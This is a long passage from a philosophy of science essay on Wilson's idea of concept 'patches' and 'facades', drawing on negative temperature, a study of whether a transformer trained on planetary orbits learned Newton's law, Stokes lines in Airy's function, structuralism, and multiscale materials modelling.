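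Under the usual rule, no engine can turn heat from a single reservoir into work without some other change. Since the 1950s, physicists who accept negative temperatures have had to reverse this rule below zero. Bauer proposes to avoid this special case by assigning a temperature to the machine that does the work, based on how energy would spread among many weakly linked copies of it. In simulations, a machine with 50 energy levels moves from its lowest level towards its highest when placed in a bath at negative temperature. Bauer can then describe the work it gains as heat flowing from a hot bath to a colder machine.

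### What each definition keeps

| Inference | Boltzmann temperature | Gibbs temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Heat flows from hotter to colder | Kept for large systems, ordered by −1/*T* | Given up |
| Large systems in equilibrium share a temperature | Kept | Fails when one is inverted |
| Absolute temperature is positive | Given up | Kept |
| More energy means more entropy | Given up | Kept |
| Entropy gives the correct pressure | Only for large systems | Kept for any size |
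| No engine has an efficiency above 1 | Given up | Kept |

Each definition preserves part of what people could infer from "temperature" before 1951, and the earlier use of the word does not determine which part matters most. A physicist who starts from heat flow will extend the word to −0.91 K, while one who starts from gas thermometers and the rule that entropy rises with energy will tend to prefer the Gibbs definition.

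The two sides seem to predict the same experimental outcomes in all the cases they discuss. Both expect a gas to warm up when it touches inverted spins, and both accept the energy distribution that Braun's group measured. Dunkel and Hilbert give a formula for converting one temperature into the other. To this extent, the disagreement is about a definition rather than facts.

But whether a definition supports a particular inference is a matter of fact or proof. The Boltzmann temperature gives the wrong pressure for one particle in a box. With many particles, the Gibbs temperature gives the wrong direction of heat flow between a gas and inverted spins. Different wording would not change either result. Guo's objection is also partly factual, since it depends on how long inverted states last and how one can reach them.

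These results suggest using the Boltzmann temperature for large systems, inverted or not, and the Gibbs temperature for small isolated ones. Dunkel and Hilbert consider a similar split and call it "adventurous at best", because they think a theory should not rest on a definition that fails in the simplest cases. On Wilson's account, such a split would be unremarkable, provided physicists know where each definition stops working. Dunkel and Hilbert still accept that "effective spin temperatures" can be very useful if people agree on how to use them, and object only to treating these as the absolute temperature.

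## Force laws in a neural network trained on orbits

The words in the earlier cases changed meaning over decades, and nobody can rerun that history with different training, but researchers can retrain a neural network. They can train it on one kind of motion, have it predict a quantity that its training never included, and see whether it extends what it learned by one rule or by several.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that could predict planets' orbits had also learned the law of gravity behind them. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data, usually to predict what comes next, and then adapted to other tasks. The researchers compared the hope behind such models to the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which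 is enough to predict where the planet will be. Newton found a law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to many other motions.

### Training on ten million solar systems

The group simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They left out the planets' weak pulls on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. For each system they recorded 1,000 positions, a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest.

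The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. Transformers usually work with tokens, which are items from a fixed list. The group therefore divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU (2 million km) wide and turned every position into a pair of bin numbers. The network learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

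On systems the network had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules. Most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, but other rules that fit those three numbers give a different next number. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a Newtonian world model should tend to learn rules based on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

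To test this, they made 100 small datasets. In each, they labelled 100 points with numbers calculated from the state by a simple linear formula, using a different formula for every dataset. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each one, which means that they briefly continued its training on the new task. For two new inputs *x* and *x*′, they calculated

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average over datasets *D* of [*m*_D(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*′)]²

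where *m*_D(*x*) is the answer from the copy trained on dataset *D*. The value is near zero if the copies treat the two inputs alike, and strongly negative if they do not. The group made the same calculation for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. If the network generalised from the state, the pairs that the oracle treated alike would be the pairs that the network treated alike, and a graph of one against the other would follow the diagonal.

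The graph was far from the diagonal. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

For simpler worlds with a limited number of states, the group reported two scores, each from 0 (an uninformative network) to 1 (a perfect one). The first measures whether the copies produce the same output when the state is the same, and the second whether they produce different outputs when the state differs. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 for a token moving along a line of five positions. It scored 0.70 and 0.62 for the board game Othello, although nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. In Othello, the networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, having often learned only enough about the board to predict a legal move.

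### From predicted forces to a formula

The group next fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force, both strength and direction, at 1 per cent of the points, or at most about ten points per orbit. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that copied the forces from the two most similar known states did well with the same labels, so the labels were enough for a learner that used the right state.

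They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that described its predictions. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Their program could combine the two masses and the distance *r* using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. It could easily have built Newton's law, which needs only *m*₁ × *m*₂ × 1/(*r* × *r*).

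They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies. The last column of the table shows each formula evaluated with both masses set to 1 and *r* in AU.

| Source | Force is proportional to | Force at 2 AU divided by force at 1 AU |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | 0.25 |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | 1.26 |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | 1 |
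| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | 1 |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | 1.16 |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) | 1 |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The strongest force they allow is less than twice the weakest, because the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 always lies between 0.54 and 1. In the simulated systems, moving a planet from 0.3 to 42 AU would weaken the true force by a factor of 19,600. The formula for galaxy 4 gives negative values at some distances, although the size of a force cannot be negative. For the oracle, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

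### Did the network use five laws?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas did differ, as reported, but this supports a weaker conclusion. Each "galaxy" was a new random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If that network followed different laws in different regions, every draw would mix the regions in about the same proportions, and the formulas should have been similar.

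The variety of formulas therefore probably comes at least partly from the search. When predictions contain large errors, many strange formulas fit them about equally badly, and which one the program returns is a matter of chance. The oracle's success doesn't rule this out, because its errors were small. Adding errors as large as the network's to the true forces and rerunning the search would test this explanation. The experiment does show that the network's forces were poor and that the search didn't recover Newton's law from any of the samples.

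The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the planets' masses, while the network received only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions contain very little information about it. The group partly made up for this by giving the network two labelled forces from every test orbit. In the test with our own planets, they also rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass from the problem and makes the failure in that test the clearer evidence. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal the ratio of the masses. The search then returned *m*₁/e^*r*, which at least makes the force weaken with distance.

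In a smaller test, the group gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet and ten force values for each of five systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. In the formula recovered from o3's answers, force was proportional to one of the masses and did not depend on distance. Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind these models are trained on, so their difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

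### Ellipses or forces

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether such models had moved from predictions to a world model, not whether they could. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can make that move and found that a few design choices matter a great deal.

One of these is the division into bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins lie close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released and tried to read each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers by a linear formula. They reached an *R*² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and a network with such a poor map can hardly calculate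 1/*r*². In experiments on a simple wave, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the amount of training data. Halving the number of bins reduces the shortfall by about 60 per cent, slightly more than doubling the data does.

The group then dropped the bins and trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors built up from step to step, often until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training mostly fixed this and made the predictions better than those of the networks with bins.

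These networks still did not favour forces until the group shortened the context, the number of past positions a network can use. To see why this matters, write **r**(*t*) for the planet's position, **a** for its acceleration and Δ*t* for the time between records. Over short intervals,

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network given only two past positions has to compute the bend from the acceleration, and so needs the force. Given a hundred, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

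The group used linear formulas to read both kinds of quantity from inside the networks.

| Positions the network can use | *R*² for force | *R*² for size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method.

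The network with two positions is Newtonian only in a limited sense. Every planet in Liu and colleagues' data orbited a star of the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. If the star lost half its mass, such a network could not detect the change from two positions and would go on using twice the true force. In Vafa and colleagues' systems, the star's mass varies tenfold, and a network would need at least a third position to infer it. The network also could not work forward in small steps for every planet. A planet that orbits a Sun-like star at 0.3 AU takes 60 days to go around, so it completes three orbits between records taken six months apart, and fitting the ellipse is the sensible method for such planets.

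Networks with more physics built in had already done better. Vafa's group notes that Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2023 from a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

### Does fine-tuning reveal what a network represents?

Liu and colleagues looked for force inside their networks, whereas Vafa's group fine-tuned a network and examined what it learned. One objection to this second method, the inductive bias probe, is that it measures how the fine-tuned copies behave, not what the network represented beforehand. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with only a few labels it might damage a useful representation or lead the network to bypass it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle,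 "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", and analyses a replication of the solar-system experiment.

Vafa's group reasonably answers that people use foundation models by adapting them to new tasks, so a representation that doesn't affect adaptation has little practical use. Researchers can also sometimes read a quantity from inside a network that never uses it. The group also found that Othello networks with better scores on the probe tended to do better when adapted to other questions about the board.

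But some of their own figures suggest that the probe can miss useful knowledge. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe's two measures. The same design without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, as good on the first measure and better on the second. Yet after both were adapted to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent, so training had taught the first network something about the board that the probe did not detect.

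An earlier experiment by Vafa and other colleagues illustrates the objection even better. In 2024 they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs. The map was tangled, and they concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of these networks. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited that activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network produced the right move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials, which shows that it uses the map.

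The errors arose because thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space. On long routes unlike those in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the network confuses that position with another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. They also found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations. This resembles the grouping of Othello boards, but here the network also had an accurate map.

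None of this shows that the orbit network contains an accurate force law. Liu and colleagues' finding about its bins makes that unlikely. However, they examined only the network's starting representation of positions, and they allow that a network might store the map in a form that linear formulas cannot recover.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* cites a 2025 study by Internò and colleagues, which found that natural video produced nearly straight paths through trained networks' representation space, while AI-generated video with physically implausible errors produced curved ones. A network's representations can thus reflect physical errors, but this is weaker than having a law that holds under new conditions.

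### Patches from physics and patches from training

The five formulas are a poor match for patches of "force" such as a wire's push on a bead and the drag between layers of air. A bead on a wire differs physically from a layer of air, and engineers get reliable answers about each. The five galaxies, however, were random samples of the same kind of system, and the predictions behind the formulas were poor in all of them.

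Kepler's ellipse is a much better match. It replaces a long calculation of forces with a few numbers for the size, shape and orientation of an orbit, which is variable reduction in Wilson's sense. It works because one heavy body dominates the motion, and it fails when a third body pulls strongly enough to matter. A physicist would put the boundary in the same place. The two-position and hundred-position networks also resemble Brandom's two investigators of hardness, who start from different materials. Both networks learned from the same orbits and can predict them, but they would extend their methods differently.

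The training task may also create patches, as in the Othello networks. These networks group together boards that have the same legal moves, even when the boards differ in many other ways, because training rewarded only the prediction of the next move. More data of the same kind might never remove the boundaries this creates.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations. Retraining a network with more data and different random starting weights should shrink or move boundaries that come from limited data, but not those that come from the physics. Networks of other designs should also find the physical boundaries, and errors should change at a recognisable physical condition, such as the point where a second planet's pull becomes important. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses paired sets of test orbits that differ in a single parameter, which is a good way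 to look for such conditions. Its controls also give the planetary models it compares the same velocities and masses, so none has the advantage the oracle had over Vafa and colleagues' network.

A sudden push would be an informative test of Liu and colleagues' networks. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and a push raises its speed by 10 per cent. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches out to a distance of 1.53, well within the range of the training data. Two steps after the push, a network given the last two positions receives only the new motion and should predict it well. A network given the last hundred still has 98 positions from the old circle. If it relies on fitting one ellipse to all of them, its predictions should be wrong until the old positions drop out of its context. If these errors appeared in every training run, the boundary would lie where the planet's recent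 motion stops being a single ellipse, which is a physical condition. If the errors instead changed from one run to the next, limited training would be the better explanation.

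## What the cases share and where they differ

Some ways of splitting a word into patches cause far more trouble than others. "Weight" stands for three quantities, but two short formulas connect them. No formulas connect the different measures of hardness as well, except within a single family of materials. The table compares all the cases on four questions.

| Case | Does the word change its reference? | An inference that stops at a boundary | Do patches overlap and disagree? | Does a deeper description explain them? |
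|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yes, among three quantities | From a scale reading to a mass, in orbit | They overlap everywhere, and formulas reconcile them | Yes, Newtonian mechanics |
| Hardness | Yes, and no property belongs to every patch | From the size of a dent to strength, outside metals | Yes, for plastics and some minerals | It explains each test but gives no overall ranking |
| Force | Sometimes, as with drag in a gas | From the shape of a wire to its push, once the wire bends | They overlap and often agree, as for a hanging lamp | Largely, through atoms and molecules |
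| Collisions | "Force" and "rigid" both shift | From one measured rebound to bodies of other shapes | Yes, over whether the ball keeps its shape | In principle, but nobody calculates a pool shot from quantum mechanics |
| Red | Yes, among reflected, transmitted and emitted light | From the colour of oil in a bottle to the colour of a smear | Yes, for the oil and for blood | It explains how things look, but not which conditions count |
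| Temperature | Physicists dispute which of two quantities it names | From "hotter" to the direction of heat flow, or from more energy to more entropy | They agree for large ordinary systems and disagree for inverted ones | Yes, counting states yields both quantities |
| Orbit network | It has no word with an established use | From old positions to the next one, after a push (nobody has tried this) | Networks with short and long contexts should disagree after a push | Yes, Newton's law of gravitation |

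In all the cases that involve words, the patches agree within a familiar range because some condition that people had no reason to mention stays the same. For example, bathroom floors do not accelerate, steels of one family share a Young's modulus, and most liquids keep their hue whether the glass is wide or narrow. The patches disagree when that condition changes. No amount of experience within the familiar range can reveal this, because every reading of the word fits that experience equally well.

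A word can change its reference without causing disagreement. "Weight" refers to something completely different in orbit than on the ground, yet two engineers who know the height and the acceleration of the floor will agree on all three numbers. In a collision, "the ball" refers to the same ball throughout, but the rigid and elastic treatments contradict each other about its shape.

The deeper descriptions in the last column explain why each patch works and where it stops, but they do not determine which meaning a word should have. Newtonian mechanics includes mass, gravitational pull and the reading on the scale, but does not determine which of them the word "weight" should refer to. Similarly, the formula that converts one temperature into the other did not settle which of them was the absolute temperature. Wilson also does not assume that there is always a deeper description. According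 to Ryckman, he is agnostic about whether one fundamental theory covers the universe, and allows that the best available understanding of nature may be a patchwork.

Patches also meet in different ways. Besides the atlas and the overlapping patchwork, Brandom describes patches separated by a thin layer where neither applies. Air at the surface of a wing is at rest, and air a little further out flows almost as if it had no viscosity. The layer between them fits neither description. On a wing moving at 50 m/s, it is less than a millimetre thick 10 cm behind the front edge. Engineers can give the layer its own equations, which makes the account more accurate but harder to use, and replaces one boundary with two. Of the cases in the table, the shock front in a violent collision is closest to this arrangement.

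### An approximation that changes form

Stokes facades, where inferences stop at a boundary but the reference stays the same, take their name from a problem about rainbows, which Freiberger (2021), in *Stokes's phenomenon*, traces to 1838. Faint extra arcs sometimes appear inside the main bow, and the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wanted to calculate their positions because similar fringes appear in telescopes. He found that the brightness of the light across the bow follows the square of a function Ai(*x*), which satisfies

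d²*y*/d*x*² = *xy*

Positive *x* lies on the dark side of the bow, and negative *x* on the side with the arcs. Airy's function was very hard to evaluate by hand. The usual series needed thirteen or fourteen terms to reach even the first extra arc. In 1850 George Gabriel Stokes found a much quicker way, using series that give good values if one stops early and absurd ones if one goes on. Keeping only the first term of each series, and writing ζ for (2/3)|*x*|^(3/2), his approximation is

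Ai(*x*) ≈ e^(−ζ) / (2√π |*x*|^(1/4)) for positive *x*

Ai(*x*) ≈ sin(ζ + π/4) / (√π |*x*|^(1/4)) for negative *x*

The first formula describes light that fades away. The second describes bright and dark bands, and puts the first dark band at *x* = −2.32, close to the true position of −2.34. Both formulas go to infinity at *x* = 0, where the true function equals 0.355.

Stokes wanted to know how one formula could turn into the other, since nothing in Airy's equation changes at zero. A sine is a sum of two exponentials whose exponents contain *i*, the square root of −1, so the approximation has one exponential on the dark side and two on the other. To find where the second comes from, Stokes let *x* be a complex number. Complex numbers fill a plane, so one can go from 2 to −2 along a half-circle and avoid the trouble at zero. The table shows what happens if one takes either formula along that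 route unchanged.

| | One exponential | Both exponentials | Airy's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 2 | 0.036 | 0.036 + 1.563*i* | 0.035 |
| *x* = −2 | 0.108 + 0.211*i* | 0.215 | 0.227 |

Each formula is accurate in the region it was derived for but fails at the other end. At −2, the missing exponential term contributes 0.108 − 0.211*i*, which cancels the imaginary part of the formula's value and doubles the real part.

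Freiberger's second article, *Stokes' phenomenon* (2021), explains where the change occurs. On the way round, the first exponential grows until the direction from zero makes an angle of 120° with the positive numbers. The second enters there, where it is smallest relative to the first. At a distance of 5 from zero, the first is about three million times the second, so adding the second barely changes the sum. The first then shrinks, matches the second in size at 180°, and drops out at 240°. Mathematicians call the directions at 120° and 240° Stokes lines.

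The coefficients have to jump in this way because the formula contains roots. Brandom describes Wilson's picture of roots as a parking garage with a ramp. If *x* starts at 1, where √*x* = 1, and moves once around zero, the root turns half as fast and reaches −1, one floor up, when *x* returns to 1. A second circuit brings the root back to 1. Airy's function, by contrast, returns to its original value after one circuit. If the first formula were carried all the way around zero without a jump, it would return to *x* = 2 with a value of size 1.56 instead of 0.036.

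This path dependence is unusually predictable. A mathematician who knows which way someone went round can say exactly what number they will get and why, but nobody has a formula that relates the two Edwins' verdicts about the aeroplane.

"Brightness" refers to the same property of light throughout, but the inferences one can draw from the approximation change. One can expect dark gaps where the sine formula holds, but not where the single exponential does. This boundary comes from the method of calculation, so someone who uses a computer to evaluate Airy's function directly can ignore Stokes lines. More computing power would not, however, help the settlers on the Moon decide which quantity "weight" refers to. The two kinds of facade therefore call for different remedies, and a person who meets an unexpected failure at a boundary has to find out which kind of facade is involved.

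### Theories that only need to overlap

De Benedetto tries to fit all these arrangements into one formal scheme. He starts from structuralism, a programme in the philosophy of science that Joseph Sneed began. It describes a theory by the systems that obey it instead of by a list of sentences. A model is a possible system that is described in the theory's terms and obeys its laws. A model of Newtonian mechanics consists of particles with their masses, their positions at every moment, and the forces on them, where the forces on each particle always add up to its mass times its acceleration.

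In the older scheme, special laws are nested inside general ones. Every system that obeys a law of friction also obeys the broader law that some force depends on velocity, and every system that obeys the broader law also obeys F = ma. The laws form a tree with F = ma as the trunk. This leaves a philosopher two ways to handle viscous drag. Putting it on the tree makes drag one more Newtonian force, so the change in the meaning of "force" disappears. Giving it a separate tree separates uses of "force" that physicists move between every day.

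De Benedetto drops the requirement that one set of models contain the other. Two connected patches need only share at least one model, and likewise some of their constraints and links to other theories. This gives him a definition for each kind of facade:

- In an uneven facade, two connected patches each allow some force functions (to take the case of "force") that the other does not.
- In a Stokes facade, the patches have exactly the same models but place different constraints on how to combine them. The rainbow needs three such patches.
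- A quasi-attribute is an extreme uneven facade, in which every two patches differ in this way and no model belongs to all of them.

A small example shows how the last of these is possible. Suppose three patches have the models {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, where each number stands for one model. Any two patches share a model, so a user can pass from each patch to the next, but no model appears in all three. Someone who checked only pairs might wrongly conclude that the patches have a common core.

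The scheme includes the classical picture as a special case. If none of the patches differ in these ways, the sets nest as before, and if one patch covers everything, the word has one meaning. The scheme also permits loops, which Wilson's lousy encyclopedia requires.

Hardness fits the definition less neatly than De Benedetto suggests. If a model contains only a ranking of samples, then a situation containing only diamond and chalk satisfies every suitable test, and the patches share a model after all. If it contains numbers on the testers' separate scales, even neighbouring patches may not share one. De Benedetto also keeps the requirement that the cases people intend one patch to cover must all lie within the other's. That suits drag, since fluids are among the things physicists want Newtonian mechanics to cover. But testers use durometers on rubber and Vickers pyramids on steel, and neither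 range includes the other. One could add a general patch for the hardness of all materials, but testers don't have one.

Overlap is also a weaker relation than containment. If A lies inside B and B inside C, then A lies inside C. But {1,2} overlaps {2,3}, and {2,3} overlaps {3,4}, while {1,2} and {3,4} share nothing. Agreement between neighbouring patches in De Benedetto's network therefore guarantees nothing about patches further apart. He calls the network a partially ordered set, which is a slip, because the relation in such a set must be transitive and cannot run in loops. His examples still hold once this is corrected.

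### What the formal version leaves out

Wilson takes "force" to refer to something physical in each patch, while De Benedetto's scheme treats it as a mathematical function that assigns numbers and directions. The scheme can show that the functions in two patches differ, but not that one corresponds to a pull and the other to migrating molecules. De Benedetto acknowledges that structuralists do not treat scientific terms in Wilson's strongly realist way, and that some structuralists are closer to anti-realism.

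De Benedetto assumes that two different properties cannot have the same mathematical representation. Given this assumption, Wilson's claim that "force" changes its reference implies that the functions must differ. Because the scheme relies on Wilson's verdict on drag, it cannot be evidence for that verdict. De Benedetto also takes it as intuitively justified that the two patches share a model, because physicists could use similar mathematics for both.

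The assumption itself looks doubtful. A barge that someone pushes with 20 N has the same force function as a barge that gains 20 kg m/s of momentum every second from exchanged sacks. The whole classes of functions might still differ, but someone would have to show it. Even if they were the same, Wilson would presumably still distinguish a push from a delivery of sacks, because the physics is different. The formal version describes how the patches overlap but omits this physics.

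### Joining patches on purpose

Most of the facades in the table grew without a plan, but engineers who build multiscale models deliberately divide a problem into patches and design the connections between them. Wilson (2022), in *Mark Wilson's "Imitation of Rigor"*, describes how this works for a steel beam. The modeller begins with the whole beam and assumes that it stretches in proportion to the load. This assumption sometimes fails because of events at a much smaller scale, as when dislocations shift and leave the steel brittle. Following a policy Wilson calls "don't scratch where it don't itch", the modeller uses a model of those events to correct the first one only when necessary.

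Homogenisation connects the scales and usually involves averaging. For example, a block might be made of many thin, equal layers of steel and aluminium, with stiffnesses of 200 and 70 gigapascals (GPa). Someone working out how the block stretches would want to treat it as a single material.

If a load stretches the block along its layers by one part in a thousand, both metals must stretch by that amount. The steel then carries 200 megapascals (MPa) and the aluminium 70, and the average stress is 135 MPa. The stiffness along the layers is therefore

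(200 + 70)/2 = 135 GPa

If instead the load pulls across the layers, each layer carries the full stress, as each link of a chain does. Under 100 MPa the steel stretches by 0.050 per cent and the aluminium by 0.143 per cent, which averages 0.096 per cent. The stiffness across the layers is

2 / (1/200 + 1/70) ≈ 104 GPa

This is the simplest estimate, because it ignores how each metal restrains the other from narrowing. It also works only if the layers are much thinner than the distance over which the load varies. A bar of just two thick layers would bend when pulled.

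No part of the block has a stiffness of 135 or 104 GPa. The block's stiffness depends on direction, although each metal is equally stiff in every direction. To get the right average, the modeller needs to know how the parts share the load as well as the two stiffnesses. The grains in granite are not arranged so regularly, so the two simple averages only indicate a range, and modellers need a more detailed sample of the rock for a better estimate.

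An average can hide a problem in the individual layers. Suppose the aluminium begins to flow at 50 MPa and can carry no more. Under an average load of 60 MPa along the layers, it carries only 31 MPa, and the averaged model needs no correction. Under 120 MPa, the averaged model predicts a stretch of 0.89 mm per metre. That stretch would require 62 MPa in the aluminium, more than it can carry. The aluminium stays at 50 MPa, so the steel must carry 190 MPa for the average to be 120, and steel under 190 MPa stretches by 0.95 mm per metre. The modeller then uses this figure to correct the averaged model. One correction is enough here, but Wilson says real materials usually need a long sequence of them.

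He adds that words such as "force" and "cause" keep reappearing in the submodels with slightly different meanings, and that people who overlook this become confused. Liston's review of *Physics Avoidance* explains the shift in "cause" with a column that buckles under a load. Take a steel ruler 30 cm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick, standing upright and free to pivot at both ends. When someone puts a weight on it, a pulse travels down the steel in about 60 millionths of a second, and further waves follow. In a model of these waves, the cause of a later state is an earlier state of the ruler. That model is very hard to calculate with. To find the load at which the ruler buckles, Euler left time out and asked only when a bent shape could stay in balance:

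*EI* d²*x*/d*y*² + *Wx* = 0

Here *x* is the sideways displacement at height *y*, *W* is the load, and *EI* measures resistance to bending. The ruler buckles at *W* = π²*EI*/*L*², where *L* is its length, or about 46 N for this ruler. The equation does not describe a sequence of events in time. "The weight caused the ruler to buckle" now refers to a series of trials in which an experimenter gradually adds weight until the load reaches 46 N. Liston concludes that the sentence has very different truth conditions in the two settings, and that many disputes about causation arise because people miss this difference.

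### "True" and "refers" as tools for coordination

An engineer can correctly say that the stress in the loaded block of steel and aluminium is 120 MPa, and also that no layer has a stress of 120 MPa. People who work with both models need a way to explain how such statements are related.

Wilson conjectures that "true" and "refers" do this job in everyday speech. As he explained to Marshall, "force" and "temperature" adjust to whichever scale a speaker is dealing with, but speakers use "true" across scales to correct what a local description gets wrong. Someone who asks what is true of the whole block, given that the aluminium has begun to flow, is asking for the 0.95 mm that the averaged model missed. People use "refers" in a related way, to state their current view of which quantity a word tracks in a given setting, such as an average over layers or the stress at one point.

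This differs from the account of truth that many philosophers take from the logician Alfred Tarski, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. For the block, this gives only that "the stress is 120 MPa" is true if and only if the stress is 120 MPa, which is correct but does not help anyone decide which stress is meant. Wilson thinks his view is closer in spirit to Anil Gupta's revision theory, in which one starts with a provisional judgement of which sentences are true, uses it to work out a better one, and repeats. The calculation for the block proceeded in a similar way.

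The suggestion describes a real use of "true", but the engineer could avoid the word by writing that the average stress is 120 MPa and the stress in the steel is 190 MPa. Both statements are then true in Tarski's sense. Wilson's proposal is more useful where people have no such formulas and must compare descriptions in ordinary language, as with granite and gneiss. Whether explaining this requires a new theory of meaning is a separate question.

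Fraser sees a difficulty in combining the proposal with Wilson's "stout" realism. Submodels at different scales may describe the same material as continuous and as made of particles, and passing averages between them does not remove the conflict. A milder realism might accept this. Fraser thinks it is harder to accommodate what Wilson calls semantic mimicry, in which a calculation seems to work because it describes one thing but really works because of another, as happened with the square pieces of the aeroplane wing. If that can happen to a model that works well, the model's success is weak evidence that it is even approximately true. Wilson can still maintain that the words refer to real properties, but he then has to treat any present statement of what they refer to, including his own account of drag, as open to later correction.

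## Whether simpler explanations of the cases suffice

Philosophers had ways to explain irregularities in a word's use long before *Wandering Significance*. The word may have several meanings, or a meaning that depends on a measuring procedure or on the occasion. It may leave some cases undecided, or refer partly to several properties at once. If one of these ideas accounts for hardness, force and the other cases, patches and facades are unnecessary. Brandom calls ambiguity, vagueness and context-dependence "hopelessly crude" tools for describing working concepts, but each of the older ideas explains some of the cases well.

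### Several meanings under one word

"Hard" is ambiguous in one way, since both exams and steel can be hard. "The steel and the exam were both hard" sounds like a joke because it uses the word in two senses at once. "The steel shaft and the rubber gasket were both harder than the customer ordered" sounds normal, even if one inspector tested the steel with a Vickers pyramid and another tested the rubber with a durometer. By this test, ordinary speakers do not use "hard" in separate senses for steel and rubber.

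A defender can reply that two meanings of a word may be closely related, like the mouth of a river and the mouth of a dog. Linguists call this polysemy, and Haueis describes concepts with a patchwork structure as polysemous. Polysemy is a much better comparison than "bank", and it explains "weight" almost completely. Physics students learn to say "mass", "gravitational pull" and "scale reading" instead, and with the formulas that connect the three, they can say everything they need to.

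Polysemy does not explain why people fail to notice which property they are tracking. Someone who mentions a bank can say at once whether she means a riverbank or a financial institution. But engineers pressed balls into steel for nearly fifty years without knowing that their hardness numbers tracked yield stress, so they could not have named yield stress as one meaning of "hardness". Polysemy also does not explain failures that occur when the reference stays the same. A dent 0.1 µm deep and a deep dent both show the pressure at which the metal flows, but only the deep one predicts the strength of a bar. The inference from hardness to strength fails for the shallow dent, although "hardness" still refers to the same property.

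### One concept for each measuring operation

The American physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize for his work at very high pressures, had to build new gauges because existing ones broke down at the pressures he produced. He then had to ask whether the new gauges still measured the same thing. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he proposed that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, a surveyor who measures a field with a tape and an astronomer who measures the distance to a star with light are strictly using two concepts of length, which should have two names. Bridgman wanted to keep physicists from repeating the mistake Einstein had exposed, which was to assume that "simultaneous" applies to distant events just as it does to nearby ones. He feared that other words hid similar assumptions.

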